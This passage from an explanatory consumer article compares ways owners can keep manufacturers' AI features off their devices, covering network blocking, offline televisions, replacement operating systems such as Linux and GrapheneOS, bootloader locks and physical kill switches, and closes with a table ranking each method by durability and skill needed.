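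Blocking servers works best against cloud features. If the owner blocks the right server, the assistant's button remains, but the assistant gets no response. The recognition servers that Anselmi and colleagues found televisions contacting would be easy to list, because their names contain "acr". Blocking can also prevent a device from downloading a model, if the block is in place before the download.

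Blocking network access cannot stop a model that is already on the device, because that model needs no connection. On the Macs that Dittmar and colleagues tested, blocking Apple's servers would have stopped the summaries but not the proofreading.

Several things defeat a blocklist:

- The maker can move the feature to a new name, or to one the owner needs. Google's AI summaries come from the same site as its search results.
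- A device can ignore the household's name server and use its own, over an encrypted connection that the blocker cannot read.
- A phone leaves the house and switches to the mobile network.

Blocking too much has drawbacks. An owner who blocked Chrome's remote configuration, for example, would lose Google's emergency shutdowns of features under attack. A device may also react badly, as Harishankar Narayanan's vacuum cleaner apparently did.

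Owners can best keep new AI features off a television by never connecting it to their home network. The set then receives no AI tile, assistant or new terms, and attackers on the internet cannot reach it, so its missing security updates hardly matter. The owner can still stream through a separate box or laptop connected to the set. The box's maker could also add AI features, but replacing a box costs far less than replacing a television.

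### Replacing the operating system

Replacing the original system removes every AI feature that came with it. The maker can no longer restore those features through updates, because it cannot update software it did not supply.

Replacing the operating system is fairly easy on a Windows laptop. The owner copies Linux, a family of free operating systems, onto a USB stick, starts the computer from it and installs it over Windows. Most of these laptops check at startup that the software carries an approved signature, but Microsoft has signed startup code for the large Linux distributions, and the owner can usually turn the check off. A reader commenting under Tsai's post, who had used Apple products for more than 40 years, was ready to switch to Linux. Switching is harder on recent Macs. Apple allows other systems, but the volunteers of the Asahi Linux project have to work out for themselves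 how each new chip works, so Linux support for new models comes later.

An owner who switches to Linux gives up the desktop versions of Microsoft Office and Adobe's programs, many online games whose anti-cheating software blocks Linux, and sometimes a fingerprint reader. Google offers Gemini Nano in Chrome for Linux, so an owner who installs Chrome out of habit may end up with the model on the disk again. A Linux distribution could also add an AI assistant, but its users could then move to another distribution.

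Phone owners face another obstacle, the bootloader, the code that starts first and checks the operating system's signature. A locked bootloader won't start any system that the maker has not signed. Google lets owners of most Pixel phones unlock it, which erases the phone's data. Samsung removed the option from its newer phones in 2025, and Apple has never offered it on the iPhone. Where the maker doesn't allow unlocking, the owner needs a security flaw and a program that exploits it, and the law on breaking software locks then applies.

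GrapheneOS, a version of Android without Google's apps, supports Pixel phones and lets the owner relock the bootloader after installation, so the phone still rejects altered software. Many other systems, such as LineageOS, generally run with the bootloader unlocked, which makes tampering easier for anyone who gets hold of the phone.

Attestation causes the most daily trouble. Some banking apps require signed evidence that the phone runs a system Google has certified, and do not work without it. Contactless payment through Google Wallet stops working for the same reason. The owner still depends on the maker for fixes to the software in the radio and other chips, so a replacement system does not keep a phone secure indefinitely.

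### Switches that cut the power

A physical switch is the only method in this section that no update can reverse. Purism's Librem 5 phone has three on its side: one for the cameras and microphone, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the mobile network. The PinePhone has a row of switches under its back cover. Framework's laptops have two beside the webcam, one for the camera and one for the microphones. Sonos also puts a microphone switch on the back of its Era speakers, and recent MacBooks disconnect the microphone in hardware when the owner closes the lid.

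A microphone switch stops a voice assistant from listening, and a radio switch cuts off cloud features, but neither affects an on-device writing tool. An owner also has to know that a control cuts the power, because a mute button may only signal the software to stop.

Ordinary devices have no switch for the processor that runs the model, because that processor does other work. Phones and recent laptops have a neural processor, a section of the main chip that does the arithmetic for AI models efficiently. It may also recognise the owner's face, improve photographs and transcribe speech, so cutting its power would disable these features too. A model could also run on the ordinary processor, as Chrome's fallback model does, and the computer cannot work without that processor.

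Hardware too weak to run an AI model can keep it off permanently, which a switch cannot do. The iPhone 15 cannot run Apple Intelligence, while the iPhone 15 Pro can, and no setting or update has changed that. A buyer who wants no on-device model can choose the weaker phone, but it will have a shorter remaining life. It can still receive cloud AI features, which need little from the device.

### Durability and skill

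Starting with the most durable:

| Means | What it achieves | What ends it | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | Cuts off a microphone, camera or radio, but no model | The owner | Very low |
| Television kept offline | Stops cloud features and all new ones | Connecting it | Very low |
| Replacement system | Removes the maker's AI and prevents its return | The project stops supporting the device | Moderate on a laptop, high on a phone |
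| Older major version | Keeps the old switch and avoids newer features | The end of security fixes | Low |
| AppLocker or a similar policy | Disables a named app | A new name for the app | Moderate |
| Network blocking | Stops cloud features and some downloads | A new address or another network | Moderate |
| Removal tool | Disables features, deletes models and blocks known downloads | An update the tool does not handle | Low with an app, moderate with commands |

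The order of the bottom three is a judgement, since nobody has tracked them over a year of updates. Removal tools come last because they depend on the most details of the maker's software. But they disable more than a policy or a blocklist does, and running one again after each update takes minutes.

For most laptop owners, Linux is the only option in the table that removes the maker's AI and keeps it off while security fixes continue. On a phone, the choice depends largely on which model the owner bought. Pixel owners can install another operating system, but owners of an iPhone already on iOS 27 can't, and they can't use RemoveMacAI either. They have only Apple's separate settings and a partial network block.
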